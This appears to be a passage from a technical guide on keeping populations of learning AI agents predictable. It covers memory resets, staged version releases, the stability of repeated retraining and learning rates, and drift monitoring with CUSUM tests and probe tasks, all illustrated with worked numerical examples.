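However, limiting each agent's memory doesn't limit how long the group keeps a convention. In Flint Ashery and colleagues' study, agents remembered only five meetings, but a group that had agreed on a word normally kept it indefinitely because every new meeting reminded the agents of it. Resetting agents one at a time may therefore leave an unwanted convention in place, and anyone forecasting the group's behaviour still has to account for the word it began with.

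The timing of resets also affects how much they disrupt the group. Suppose a Llama 3.1 group has agreed on M and the designer resets one agent. That agent picks Q with probability 0.492 in its next meeting and only about 0.03 in the one after, so the reset causes about half a failed meeting on average. If the designer resets every agent at once, the group loses its convention and has to reach agreement again, and it may choose a different word.

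Shorter memories are easier to model but can make a group less stable. A window of two meetings reduces the number of possible memories from 1,365 to 21. But a Llama 3.1 agent that remembers matching on M and then meeting a partner who chose Q picks M only 16 per cent of the time. With such a short window, one newly reset agent could easily lead its partner to abandon the agreed word.

Resets also discard useful information. A foraging robot that had just lost its window of 50 pucks would have to choose a colour based on the two or so pucks it saw in its next look. An assistant would forget its user's preferences and might repeat mistakes it had already corrected. The designer can keep some of this information in a store that agents can read but not change. The reset must also cover any files or shared logs the agents write, or they can reload what the designer meant to remove.

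### Replacing agents by versions

Agents with fixed parameters will eventually need replacing, because their tasks and surroundings change. The designer can collect data from the agents in operation, train a new version offline, and test it before release. The modeller then measures the new version's transition rates and recalculates the forecast. The rates stay constant between releases, and everyone knows that the old forecast expires when the new version is released.

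During a staged release, the model needs separate states for the old and new versions. Suppose the new version in the two-task example moves to task A at 0.03 per minute and leaves at 0.07, so 30 per cent of its agents will be on A instead of 20 per cent. Replacing ten of the 100 agents raises the forecast number on A from 20 to 21, which is far too small a change to notice when readings have a standard deviation of 4. The modeller should therefore track the ten new agents separately. Their average share on A over an eight-hour day has a standard error of about three percentage points, which is small enough to distinguish 30 per cent from 20 per cent.

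Releasing a new version to a small share of agents first isn't necessarily safe if agents influence one another. Flint Ashery and colleagues took groups that had agreed on one word and added agents that always used another. With Llama 3, 2 per cent of the group, or one agent in 48, could be enough to convert the rest. With Llama 2, it could take 67 per cent. Any smaller share left the group using a mixture of words. If a new version behaved like these committed agents, it might change a whole Llama 3 group in the first stage of release. In a Llama 2 group, it might not change the whole group until two-thirds of the agents had been replaced, after the early stages had seemed safe.

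The modeller should therefore look for such thresholds in the equations and test mixed groups separately before release. Restoring the old version may not undo the change if the agents keep their memories, because a group that has adopted a new convention can maintain it without the agents that introduced it.

Regulators already accept some planned changes of this kind. In the United States, the maker of an AI-enabled medical device can submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes future modifications and how the maker will test them. Once the regulator authorises the plan, the maker can carry out those modifications without further submissions. Similarly, under the EU's AI Act, a high-risk system that continues to learn doesn't need a new assessment for changes that the provider specified in advance and that were part of the initial assessment. A designer could do the same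 for a population of agents by stating in advance which rates a new version may change, and by how much.

### When repeated retraining settles

Retraining can create a feedback loop, because a new version learns from data collected under the old one and then changes the data again. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, worked out when repeated retraining settles on a version that further retraining would leave unchanged. The condition is

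sβ/γ < 1

Each retraining multiplies the model's distance from the stable version by at most sβ/γ. Here s is the sensitivity of the data, or how far their distribution can move per unit of change in the model's parameters. β is the most that the slope of the loss, the error that training minimises, can change per unit of change in the parameters or the data. γ is the minimum curvature of the loss and must be above zero.

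Suppose a group of assistants share a forecast θ of the wait for a busy tool, in minutes. Each retraining sets θ to the average wait recorded under the previous forecast. With squared-error loss, β and γ are both 2, so retraining settles if s is below 1. A long forecast leads some assistants to avoid the tool, which shortens the wait. If the average wait is 14 − 0.4θ, then s = 0.4. From an initial forecast of 14 minutes, successive retrainings give 8.4, 10.6, 9.7 and 10.1, approaching a stable forecast of 10.

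If the assistants react more strongly, so that the average wait is 22 − 1.2θ, a forecast of 10 minutes would still be exactly right. But starting from a forecast of 14 minutes, repeated retraining gives forecasts of 5.2, 15.8 and 3.1 minutes, and the error grows each time. Frequent retraining would make this group less predictable even though each version fitted its training data perfectly.

Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024) proved in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* that retraining converges for a broader class of problems when it uses data from earlier versions as well as the latest one. In the example with the stronger reaction, averaging the waits under the last two versions gives 5.2, 10.5, 12.6, 8.2 and 9.6, which gradually settle towards 10. Limiting the size of each update is another option.

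Perdomo and colleagues also show that retraining may never settle if any of their assumptions fails. In one example, the outcome is 0 when the parameter is at least one half and 1 otherwise, so retraining alternates between 1 and 0 forever. A population near a tipping point could behave similarly, because one extra agent of a new version might change the convention and therefore most of the data. With limited data, they guarantee only that full retraining will bring the parameters close to the stable version, and only if sβ/γ is below one half.

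A neural network's loss generally doesn't have the required curvature in the network's parameters. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) reformulates the problem so that the data depend on the network's predictions instead of its parameters. This suits agents, because two networks with different parameters can behave identically.

The theory also assumes that a version produces the same data whenever the designer deploys it. Agents that remember conventions from earlier versions violate this assumption. A designer could test the assumption by briefly redeploying an old version and comparing the new data with the original records.

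Nobody is likely to know s, β and γ for a population of language-model agents, but the designer can see whether each retraining makes a smaller change than the last. In the example that settles, the forecast changes by 5.6 minutes, then 2.2, then 0.9. If the changes grow, the designer should stop releasing new versions until the agents react less strongly or the training data include earlier versions.

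## Limiting how fast agents adapt

Some agents need to adapt between releases because their conditions change. A designer can let them keep learning in operation but limit how fast they change. The limit gives the modeller time to measure the rates again, and it can stop agents that react to one another from overcorrecting.

### Separating timescales

In the two-task example, any gap between the share on task A and its settled value shrinks with a time constant of 1/(a + b), or 10 minutes. If learning takes much longer than 10 minutes to change the rate a noticeably, the share stays close to a/(a + b), calculated with the current a. The modeller can then treat the rates as constant in each forecast and update them from time to time. This is called separation of timescales.

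Suppose a rises steadily from 0.02 to 0.04 per minute. If the rise takes eight hours, the average number of agents on task A is at most about a third of an agent behind the formula. If it takes 20 minutes, the formula gives 33 agents at the end, but the true average is only 28. The lag is roughly how fast the settled number moves times the settling time. If the lag is to stay below one agent, learning can move the settled number by at most one agent every ten minutes.

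Measuring the switching rates takes longer than the population takes to settle. With 80 agents on task B, about 1.6 switch to task A per minute, so the modeller needs about an hour to observe the 100 switches required to estimate the rate *a* to within 10 per cent. Even in the eight-hour case, *a* rises by about 12 per cent in the first hour. In this example, the practical limit on how fast agents can adapt therefore depends on how quickly the modeller can measure the rates.

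Limiting how fast an agent's parameters change doesn't always limit how fast its behaviour changes. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* relies on small learning rates to separate the timescales, but some of its agents choose the action with the highest Q-value except for occasional random choices. Their action probabilities stay fixed while the Q-values drift, then jump when a different action's Q-value becomes the highest. With two actions and a 10 per cent chance of choosing at random, the probability of taking the first action can drop from 95 to 5 per cent in a single update, however small the learning rate. A speed limit should therefore apply to the action probabilities.

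### A stability limit for agents that react to one another

In the two-task example, the agents don't respond to what the others do. If they did, fast learning could keep the group from settling at all. Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues (2019), in *The route to chaos in routing games*, analysed a large population choosing between two routes that become more costly as more agents use them. After each round, every agent multiplies its probability of taking each route by (1 − ε) raised to the power of that route's cost, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Here ε is the step size. If x is the share of agents on the first route and x′ is the share in the next round, then

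logit x′ = logit x − a(x − b)

where logit x = ln(x/(1 − x)). In this equation, a and b are not the switching rates of the two-task example. The equilibrium share, at which both routes cost the same, is b. The strength of the agents' correction is

a = (α + β)N ln(1/(1 − ε))

where N is the total load, and α and β are the costs that one more unit of load adds to the first and second routes.

Whether the group settles depends on what happens to a small error. Near equilibrium, changing x by a small amount δ changes logit x by δ/(b(1 − b)). If the share is off by δ in one round, the error δ′ in the next round therefore satisfies

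δ′/(b(1 − b)) = δ/(b(1 − b)) − aδ

δ′ = [1 − ab(1 − b)]δ

The expression in square brackets is the slope of the map at equilibrium. Errors shrink if the slope is between −1 and 1, which requires a to be below 2/(b(1 − b)). For b = 0.5, the limit is 8, and Chotibut and colleagues prove that when a is below 8, the group settles from any starting share other than 0 or 1. For b = 0.7, the limit is about 9.5. If the slope is between −1 and 0, the group overshoots by less each round. A designer who wants no overshoot near equilibrium must keep a below half the limit.

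A larger step size increases a because each agent reacts more strongly to a given difference in cost. A larger load increases it because the same imbalance in shares creates a larger difference in cost. Suppose each agent on a route adds 0.1 minutes to everyone's journey there, and ε is 0.05. Then a is about 1 with 100 agents, 8 with about 780, and 10.3 with 1,000. A group that settled in a pilot could therefore start to oscillate after it grew, even if no agent's learning rule changed. If the designer adds capacity in proportion to the number of agents, α and β fall and a stays the same.

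### Forecasting beyond the limit

With b = 0.5 and a = 10, the share of the group on the first route ends up alternating between about 14 and 86 per cent. As a increases further, the swings approach 0 and 100 per cent. For any other value of b, a large enough value of a produces chaos. The population can then follow cycles of every length, and some pairs of starting shares lead to histories that repeatedly come arbitrarily close and then separate. Small errors in the measured share can therefore ruin a forecast for a particular round, even though the map is deterministic.

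The average share over many rounds is still predictable, because Chotibut and colleagues prove that it converges to exactly b, however large a is. The range is predictable too. With b = 0.7 and a = 15, for example, the share eventually stays between 30 and 99.9 per cent while averaging 70 per cent. The average is enough to estimate a route's total use over a month, but planning capacity for the busiest round requires the range.

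A model can predict the average share correctly and still get the average cost wrong, because the group's total cost depends on the square of the share. The average cost is 1 + V/(b(1 − b)) times the cost at equilibrium, where V is the variance of the share over time. In the example that alternates between 14 and 86 per cent, the average cost is about 50 per cent higher than at equilibrium. The result for the average share also depends on costs rising linearly with load.

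Reducing the step size over time doesn't guarantee stability if the load grows. With a step size of 1/√n in round n, the step halves between rounds 100 and 400, but if the load doubles meanwhile, *a*, which combines the two, hardly changes. Chotibut and colleagues show that a population growing in proportion to √n can remain chaotic forever. They also cite simulations in which just 20 devices, using the same learning rule or a close variant, failed to settle when choosing among three wireless networks.

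### Updating a few agents at a time

Another way to slow the group is to stagger the updates. If a random tenth of the agents update in each round and the others keep their old probabilities, the slope near equilibrium becomes

0.9 + 0.1[1 − ab(1 − b)]

With a = 10 and b = 0.5, staggering changes the slope from −1.5 to 0.75. An error of 4 percentage points shrinks to 3 in the next round, whereas without staggering it would become an error of 6 points in the other direction. If a share s of the agents update at a time, the limit on a is 2/(sb(1 − b)), which is 80 in this example.

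Reducing everyone's step size so that a falls from 10 to 1 also gives a slope of 0.75. Staggering is useful when the designer can't change the learning rule, for example because another company supplies the agents. But agents that update in different rounds respond to different imbalances, so their probabilities can diverge, and a single rate then describes the whole group less accurately.

Staggering works only if the updates are separate. If the same alert prompts every agent to update, they move together again. The agents also need fresh information. Suppose ten groups update one after another, but all use a measurement taken before the first group moved. Their moves add up to one full update, and the slope is back to −1.5.

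### Acting on old information

A simple equation shows how much delay a group can tolerate. Let x(t) now be the gap between the share and its equilibrium value. Agents correct the gap at a rate k, using information that is τ minutes old:

dx/dt = −kx(t − τ)

The gap shrinks steadily if there is no delay. A delay makes the agents keep correcting after the gap has closed, because their information is out of date. At the stability limit, the gap swings back and forth by a constant amount. Substituting x = cos(ωt) into the equation shows that this happens when ω = k and kτ = π/2, or about 1.57. The swings die away if kτ is smaller and grow if it is larger.

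Agents that correct at 0.2 per minute can therefore tolerate information up to 7.9 minutes old. If it is 5 minutes old, they overshoot but eventually settle. If it is 10 minutes old, the swings grow until something else stops them, such as every agent being on the same route. To avoid any overshoot, kτ must be no more than 1/e, or about 0.37, which allows a delay of only 1.8 minutes. Halving the correction rate doubles the delay the group can tolerate. The foraging robots that watched one another also overshot because their windows held outdated counts.

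Research on computer networks identifies much the same two factors. According to Fischer and Vöcking, the difficulty of avoiding oscillation depends on how steeply delays rise with traffic and on the maximum age of the information. In *Adaptive Routing with Stale Information* (2005), they studied agents that occasionally sample another path and switch to it with some probability, so traffic shifts gradually.

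Greedy agents, which always take the path that looked best, are much harder to stabilise. *Incentivizing Stable Path Selection in Future Internet Architectures* (2020) shows that a group of only greedy agents oscillates whenever information is delayed, and that older information makes the swings larger and slower. This fits the equation, because a greedy agent reacts fully to even a tiny difference between paths, so k is effectively unlimited. A mix of strategies can make the group stable.

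These oscillations have caused problems in practice. Jonglez and Gaujal, in *Distributed and Adaptive Routing Based on Game Theory*, recall that early delay-based routing made the ARPANET, a forerunner of the internet, almost unusable under high load. *A delay-based routing metric* (2014) describes a simulation in which the routing protocol switched every few minutes between two identical routes that could become congested. The same protocol had no stability problems in an experiment where its traffic was too light to affect the delays, so the oscillations required feedback from the agents' choices.

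### How two learning rates select the outcome

A speed limit can also change where a group ends up. An agent in a large population may need to learn both what its actions cost and how the population is distributed. Angiuli, Fouque and Laurière (2020), in *Unified Reinforcement Q-Learning for Mean Field Game and Control Problems*, found that the ratio of these two learning rates decides which solution the agent reaches. Their method repeats two updates:

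μ_{k+1} = μ_k + ρ^μ P(Q_k, μ_k)

Q_{k+1} = Q_k + ρ^Q T(Q_k, μ_k)

Here μ is the estimated distribution of the population, Q is the table of estimated costs, and ρ^μ and ρ^Q are their learning rates. P and T are the differences between the current estimates and the values that the latest information implies.

If Q changes much faster than μ, the agent finds its best response to a nearly fixed population, and the population estimate slowly adjusts to that response. The process ends in a Nash equilibrium, where no agent can do better by changing only its own behaviour. If μ changes much faster than Q, the agent sees the effect of each change in its behaviour as though the whole population had made the same change. It then reaches the solution a central planner would choose to minimise everyone's cost.

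Angiuli and colleagues tested this on a problem with known exact solutions. Agents moved along a line, and their costs depended on their speed, their position and the population's average position. The learning rates for Q and μ fell as 1/(1 + k)^ω, where k is the number of times an agent has used an action (for Q) or the number of training episodes (for μ). With ω = 0.55 for Q and 0.85 for μ, the agents approached the Nash equilibrium, where the average position is about 0.8. With ω = 0.65 for Q and 0.15 for μ, they approached the planner's solution, where it is about 0.1. A modeller who knew the agents' costs and learning rule, but not the ratio of the two learning rates, wouldn't know which average to forecast.

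In *Why does the two-timescale Q-learning converge to different mean field solutions?*, An, Lu and colleagues (2024) demonstrated the effect with two variables. With learning rates of 1 for Q and 0.001 for μ, the process ended at Q = 1 and μ = 0. With the rates swapped, both variables ended at 0.5. The starting values they tried made no difference. They also derived upper limits for fixed learning rates. Within these limits, and if further conditions hold, the process converges to within an error of roughly ρ^Q, the learning rate for Q. Smaller learning rates therefore make the final state more accurate but slow convergence.

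Later proofs have made these results more precise. *Convergence of Multiscale Reinforcement Q-Learning Algorithms for Mean Field Game and Control* (Angiuli, Fouque and colleagues, 2023) finds that the planner's problem requires several population distributions, so it uses a separate algorithm for each kind of solution. *Convergence of Actor-Critic Learning for Mean Field Games and Mean Field Control* (2025) proves convergence for an idealised method with three timescales and continuous states. But *Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games, with Applications to Economics* (2021) says that the main challenge in specific applications is choosing the rates well.

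The 2020 experiments are only indirect evidence about a deployed group of separate agents, because they used one representative agent that learned about the population from its own history. Even so, a designer who slows one of the two rates should test the group again, because the change could alter the outcome the group reaches as well as delay it.

### Noise, exploration and scarce resources

When agents learn with a fixed step size and persistent noise, they generally don't converge to a single point. *Multi-agent learning under uncertainty* (Lotidis, Mertikopoulos and colleagues, 2025) proves that in strongly monotone games, where incentives consistently push agents back towards equilibrium, the group may keep moving away from equilibrium but always returns in finite time and spends most of its time nearby. In such a game, a modeller can forecast a range for the group's behaviour and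 how often the group will leave that range. These guarantees may fail in other games.

Making agents choose more randomly can also stabilise learning. According to *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), if agents receive a strong enough reward for varying their actions, the game has only one equilibrium and learning converges to it. The added randomness reduces performance. The Q-learner in the earlier example picked the better of two actions 88 per cent of the time, but would pick it only 52 per cent of the time if its choices were 20 times less sensitive to the Q-values.

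Another approach is for agents to update less and less often. In *Learning under Opponent Unawareness in Linear-Quadratic Stochastic Games* (2026), agents learn without accounting for the other players. Each keeps its strategy fixed for a period, then updates it and starts a longer period. The paper proves that the agents converge to the Nash equilibrium under a stability condition. When the game itself limits how fast they converge, the error shrinks with time t roughly as t^(ln ζ/ln λ), where λ is the factor by which each period grows and ζ, between 0 and 1, is higher for less stable games. With ζ = 0.9, halving the error means multiplying the total running time by about 96 if the periods double, and by about 9,000 if they quadruple.

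Slower learning won't remove every cycle. *Learning Dynamics of the Influencer's Game in Resource Landscapes* (2026) studies players who compete for resources by choosing positions. Both gradient ascent and Q-learning produced cycles. With both methods, the equilibrium became unstable when each player's competitive reach fell below roughly the same theoretical threshold, though the exact points differed. To keep that equilibrium stable, a designer would have to change the game, in this case by widening each player's reach.

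Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, studied adaptation among seven agents built on small language models. In each round, every agent decided whether to use a resource that had room for only some of them. The language models' parameters stayed fixed, and the agents adapted only by changing how far they followed or opposed their models' forecasts of demand. Johnson compared these groups with agents that chose independently, each using the resource with a probability equal to the number of places divided by seven.

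Independent choices overload the resource in 32 per cent of rounds when it has two places and in 36 per cent when it has five. Groups of different models that adapted did worse than this with two places but had almost no overloads with five. The comparison favours the independent agents, because they chose with a probability based on the capacity, which the adaptive agents didn't know. The adaptive agents that could sense one another avoided overloads partly by leaving some of the five places unused, since only three or four agents used the resource on average. Johnson didn't vary the speed of adaptation, so the study can't show whether a speed limit would have helped when places were scarce.

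### Limits per update and limits in total

A limit on each update doesn't limit how far an agent moves over many updates. A common limit uses KL divergence, a measure of how much the new action probabilities differ from the old ones, in units called nats. Total variation is easier to interpret, because it is the largest change in the probability of any event. Pinsker's inequality connects the two:

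total variation ≤ √(KL/2)

With a cap of 0.01 nats, total variation is at most √0.005 = 0.071, so one update can change a probability by up to seven percentage points. Adding these bounds gives 0.14 after two updates and 1.06 after 15. Since total variation can never exceed 1, the summed bound gives no information after 15 updates. The cap does allow large changes, since about ten updates in the same direction can raise the probability of an action from 50 to 99 per cent.

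Even one update can change the probability of a rare action too much. Suppose each agent on task B decides once a minute whether to switch tasks, and switches with probability 0.02. A single update within the cap of 0.01 nats can more than double that probability, and doubling it was enough to move the settled number of agents on task A outside the tolerance.

A limit on total distance restricts how far an agent's behaviour can move from what the modeller measured, however many updates have happened since. If neither switching probability in the two-task example can move more than 0.01 from its measured value, the average number of agents on task A settles between 10 and 30, even if the agents come to differ from one another. The designer must check the distance for every situation that matters to the forecast, because an average over all situations could hide a large change in one.

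The table compares four kinds of limit in the routing example with b = 0.5 and a = 10. Without a limit, the group would alternate between 14 and 86 per cent.

| Limit | Effect in the routing example | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Step size: a tenth of the original correction | The slope changes from −1.5 to 0.75, and the group settles | Small changes add up, and a growing load can make the group unstable again |
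| Update frequency: every agent updates every tenth round | The slope stays at −1.5, so the swings are just as large but ten times slower | Agents still overcorrect together |
| Share updating: a random tenth in each round | The slope changes to 0.75, and the group settles | A shared trigger or old information can make the agents move together |
| Total distance: probabilities stay within 0.05 of the measured 0.5 | The group alternates between 45 and 55 per cent, and the average cost is 1 per cent above its minimum | Agents can still oscillate within the limit, and can't follow a larger change in conditions |

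Less frequent updates are still useful because they give the group time to settle, new information time to arrive and the modeller time to measure the rates. But agents that overcorrect also need a smaller step size or staggered updates. *Congestion Avoidance in Computer Networks with a Connectionless Network Layer, Part I* reports that methods with smaller oscillations took longer to reach their target, so the designer shouldn't make the step much smaller than stability requires.

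A total limit is worth adding in either case because it is the only one of the four that keeps the agents near the behaviour the modeller measured. When many agents reach that limit, the designer can measure their current behaviour, recalculate the forecast and decide whether to set a new reference point. Resetting the reference point automatically after each update would turn the total limit into a limit per update.

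## Monitoring for drift

Agents can change in ways their designer failed to forbid, and their surroundings can change even if they don't. Either can make a forecast wrong, so someone has to keep checking it while the agents operate. Drift is a gradual departure of the agents' behaviour from the behaviour the modeller measured. A procedure for detecting it has six steps:

1. Choose what to measure.
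2. Record a baseline, which is the average and normal spread of each measurement while the agents behave as modelled.
3. Compare new observations with the forecast.
4. Set a threshold for raising an alarm.
5. Find the cause of any alarm.
6. Respond in proportion to the problem.

### The forecast and the baseline

A model's forecast can differ from the baseline measured in the system before any drift. When 80 per cent of the pucks were red, Lerman and colleagues' model predicted that 16 robots would be foraging for red pucks, but the simulation had 14. An alarm centred on 16 would soon go off even though no robot's rule had changed. The designer should therefore record the forecast's error at the start, then check for drift by comparing later readings with the baseline.

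A baseline may also have to change over the course of a run. In *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026) let 50 language-model agents with memories talk to whomever they liked, and ran the same simulated world ten times. In every run, the agents contacted many others at first and then narrowed down to a few regular partners. A monitor that used the first few hours as a fixed baseline would raise an alarm in all ten runs, even though this narrowing is normal. A better baseline for each hour of a new run would be the same hour of earlier runs.

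### A cumulative-sum test

In the two-task example, the model forecasts 20 agents on task A with a standard deviation of 4. The simplest alarm goes off when a single reading is more than three standard deviations from the forecast, which means fewer than 8 agents or more than 32. It catches large jumps quickly but is slow to catch small shifts because it ignores earlier readings.

A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) test adds up small deviations until they are too large to be chance. Let y_i be the i-th reading's distance from the forecast in standard deviations, so a reading of 24 gives y_i = 1. The test keeps one sum for upward shifts and one for downward shifts:

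C⁺_i = max(0, C⁺_{i−1} + y_i − k)

C⁻_i = max(0, C⁻_{i−1} − y_i − k)

The alarm goes off when either sum exceeds the threshold h. Subtracting the allowance k at every reading keeps ordinary fluctuations from building up. According to *Statistical Process Control* (2026), a set of lecture slides, the best allowance is half the shift the designer wants to detect. If readings are normally distributed, a reading y gives a log-likelihood ratio of δ(y − δ/2) for a shift of size δ. Only readings above δ/2 favour the shift, so only they should raise the sum.

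With k = 0.5 and h = 5, the monitor updates two sums every half hour. It adds the agent count minus 22 to the upper sum and 18 minus the count to the lower sum, then replaces any negative sum with zero. It raises an alarm when either sum exceeds 20. Suppose the average rises to about 24 and the next nine readings are 25, 21, 27, 23, 26, 22, 28, 24 and 25. The upper sum goes 3, 2, 7, 8, 12, 12, 18, 20 and 23, so the alarm goes off at the ninth reading. None of these readings would have triggered the three-standard-deviation rule.

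An approximation due to the statistician David Siegmund gives the average number of readings before one of the sums raises an alarm:

L = (e^(−2Δm) + 2Δm − 1) / (2Δ²)

Δ is the average of y minus k for the upper sum, and m = h + 1.166. The 1.166 corrects for taking readings at intervals instead of continuously. If nothing has shifted, Δ is −0.5 and L is 938. The lower sum is equally likely to raise a false alarm, so together they produce one about every 469 readings. If the average rises to 24, Δ is 0.5 and L is 10.3. The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives more exact values of 465 and 10.4, instead of 469 and 10.3. The table converts the chapter's figures to times, with a reading every 30 minutes.

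| Average number on task A | Average time to an alarm, three-standard-deviation rule | Average time to an alarm, CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| 20 (no shift) | 7.7 days | 9.7 days |
| 22 | 3.2 days | 19 hours |
| 24 | 22 hours | 5.2 hours |
| 28 | 3.2 hours | 2 hours |
| 32 | 1 hour | 1.3 hours |

The CUSUM test has fewer false alarms and detects small shifts much faster, while the simple rule is slightly faster for very large ones. People often run both, according to the chapter. A rise of only about a quarter in the switching rate *a* is enough to produce an average of 24 agents, which is still well within the user's tolerance of ten. The test therefore usually gives a warning while the forecast is still usable.

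These figures are for independent readings. Readings 30 minutes apart have a correlation of e^(−0.1 × 30) = 0.05, and adjusting the approximation for even this small correlation shortens the interval between false alarms to about 300 readings, or roughly six days. Raising the threshold from 5 to about 5.5 restores the original interval and delays detection by about one reading. Readings taken every five minutes would have a correlation of 0.61, which would cause far more false alarms.

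An inaccurate baseline also causes false alarms. If the designer estimates the average from only 20 readings, the estimate has a standard error of 0.9 agents. A baseline that is wrong by that much produces a false alarm about every 165 readings. The chapter adds that the estimated standard deviation will be too low about half the time, which makes the limits too narrow. It recommends widening the limits, which delays detection only slightly.

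### What the count can miss

Doubling both switching rates leaves the average and spread of the count unchanged, so a CUSUM test on the count can't detect it. But each agent then stays on task A for an average of 6.25 minutes instead of 12.5, and the group recovers from a disturbance twice as fast. Forecasts of travel costs or response times based on the old rates would be wrong.

Counting the switches reveals the change in a single reading. With the original rates, about 48 agents move from B to A every half hour, with a standard deviation of about 6. With doubled rates, about 96 do, which is eight standard deviations above the baseline and enough to trigger the alarm.

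Switches can also give an earlier warning when the count does change. If *a* rises enough to put 24 agents on task A, the number of switches rises to about 58 per half hour, an increase of 1.6 standard deviations. A CUSUM test on the switches would detect this in about five readings instead of ten. If the monitor can't observe individual switches, it can take frequent counts and measure their correlation. When the rates double, the correlation between counts five minutes apart falls from 0.61 to 0.37.

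The spread of the count also needs its own test. Agents that learn from a shared log can become correlated, which in the earlier example left the average at 20 but raised the standard deviation from 4 to 13. This would set off the test for the average and might lead the designer to look for a shift that hadn't happened. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* describes a second CUSUM test that uses

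v = (√|y| − 0.822) / 0.349

This quantity, v, averages zero under normal conditions and rises when readings spread out in either direction. With an allowance of 0.25 and a threshold of 6, the test for the spread detects a 50 per cent increase in the standard deviation in about 19 readings. A shift in the average also raises v, so the designer has to look at both tests. If only the spread has increased, the test for the average may cross its threshold briefly, while the test for the spread crosses its threshold and stays above it.

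### Slow drift and moving baselines

Some monitors compare each reading with recent history instead of a fixed baseline. This avoids false alarms when conditions change normally, but these monitors can miss slow drift because the recent readings have drifted too.

Suppose the average number of agents on task A starts at 20 and rises by half an agent a day, reaching 30, the edge of the tolerance, after 20 days. A CUSUM test with a fixed baseline of 20 would usually raise an alarm within five days. If the monitor instead resets the baseline every day to the previous day's average, readings stay about half an agent above the baseline, however far the group has moved. Even if each day's average were known exactly, the monitor would raise about three alarms in the 20 days, compared with about two if nothing had changed, so an operator would have little reason to treat the extra alarm as a warning.

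The same weakness affects a large study of language models offered over the internet. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) compared the latest 24 hourly samples from each endpoint (one provider's address for one model) with the 24 before them. It flagged a change only if the difference was large in absolute terms and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. This rule suits the study's purpose of finding sudden updates without many false alarms, but it could miss a change of the same total size spread over two months.

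The designer should keep the original baseline for as long as the forecast built on it is in use. A moving baseline can run alongside it to show when a sudden change occurred.

### Probe tasks

An alarm shows that something has changed, but not what. The switching rate to task A might rise because the agents have come to prefer it, or because more work of that kind is arriving. A probe task, which is a fixed input that the designer gives the agents at regular intervals under the same conditions, helps to separate these explanations. If the responses to it change by more than chance would explain, the agents or the software running them must have changed.

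| | Probe responses unchanged | Probe responses changed |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast still accurate | No sign of drift | The agents have changed, but the effects cancel out or haven't reached the count yet |
| Forecast now wrong | The surroundings or the contacts between agents have probably changed | The agents have changed, and the surroundings may have changed too |

An agent with a memory might remember a probe and behave differently afterwards. Alisch and colleagues avoided this by testing copies. At eleven points over 65 hours, they saved each agent's complete state, including its memory, and tested the copy outside the simulated world while the original continued undisturbed.

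Testing the same model in several conditions can also narrow down the cause. The designer can give the probe to the bare language model, to an agent with its usual instructions and an empty memory, and to a copy of that agent with its current memory. If only the last one's responses have changed, the memory is responsible. Memory can have a large effect. Alisch and colleagues gave the memory of one strongly authoritarian agent to 20 others. On personality tests, this moved the recipients about 60 per cent of the way towards the donor, slightly further than giving them the donor's personality instructions did.

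Probing the bare model can be very cheap. Chauvin and colleagues sent each endpoint the single letter "x" and requested a reply of one token, which is a word or part of a word. They recorded the log probabilities, which show how likely the model was to produce each of several tokens. These probabilities vary slightly between identical requests, so the test compares averages over many of them. In experiments on five small open models, the test could detect a single step of further training, although it was much less sensitive to LoRA, a form of training that makes smaller changes. Hourly monitoring would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 and $332 for two existing methods.

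One study monitored 189 endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes on 29 of them. No provider confirmed any of these changes, so the false-alarm rate is unknown. The method can't distinguish a new model from new hardware, and either change may not affect a population forecast. It is best used to decide when to run probes that resemble the agents' real decisions.

Those probes may need many repetitions if the decision is rare. Suppose an agent on task B decides once a minute and has a 0.02 probability of switching at each decision. With 500 probes, the designer would expect 10 switches with a standard deviation of about 3, and so could detect a doubling to 20 but not a rise to 12. If the decision comes down to one token and the endpoint returns log probabilities, the designer can read the probability directly.

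When log probabilities aren't available, the designer can compare text. *You've Changed* (2025) uses a fixed set of prompts and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. The method also detects changes in the share of text that comes from each of several models. This could help a designer check whether the mix of agent versions still matches the one used in the forecast.

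Robots can detect faults by comparing themselves with one another. *Resilient robot teams* (2022), a review, describes a method in which a robot that detects a change checks whether the others have detected it too. If they haven't, the robot is probably faulty. *Predictive Fault Tolerance for Autonomous Robot Swarms* (2023) lists other methods, including comparing a robot's behaviour with a simulation of what it should be doing. Comparing agents with one another works badly if they all learn from the same log, because they may change together. The monitor would then misclassify a change in the agents as a change in their surroundings.

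### Evidence on language-model agents

*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) proposes an Agent Stability Index that combines 12 measures. Three measures of response consistency make up 30 per cent of the index. Tool use and coordination between agents make up 25 per cent each. The remaining 20 per cent covers output length, new kinds of error and how often people have to intervene. The first 20 interactions serve as the baseline, and an index below 0.75 in three consecutive windows of 50 interactions counts as drift.

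Rath reports task success rates of 87.3 per cent for stable systems and 50.6 per cent for drifting ones. These figures come from 847 simulated workflows with synthetic labels for correct answers. Rath modelled the behaviour of GPT-4 and two Claude models rather than measuring agents in operation, so the size of the fall depends on the simulation's assumptions. The comparison is also partly circular, because human interventions and disagreement between agents lower the index, and Rath then presents both as consequences of a low index.

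Combining the measures can hide a serious change. If all three measures of tool use fell from 1 to 0 and the others stayed perfect, the index would be exactly 0.75, which isn't low enough to report drift. A designer could track the 12 measures separately, but 12 independent CUSUM tests with the usual settings would produce a false alarm about every 19 hours. Raising each threshold from 5 to about 7.5 would bring the rate back to one every ten days, but detecting a shift of one standard deviation would then take about 15 readings instead of ten.

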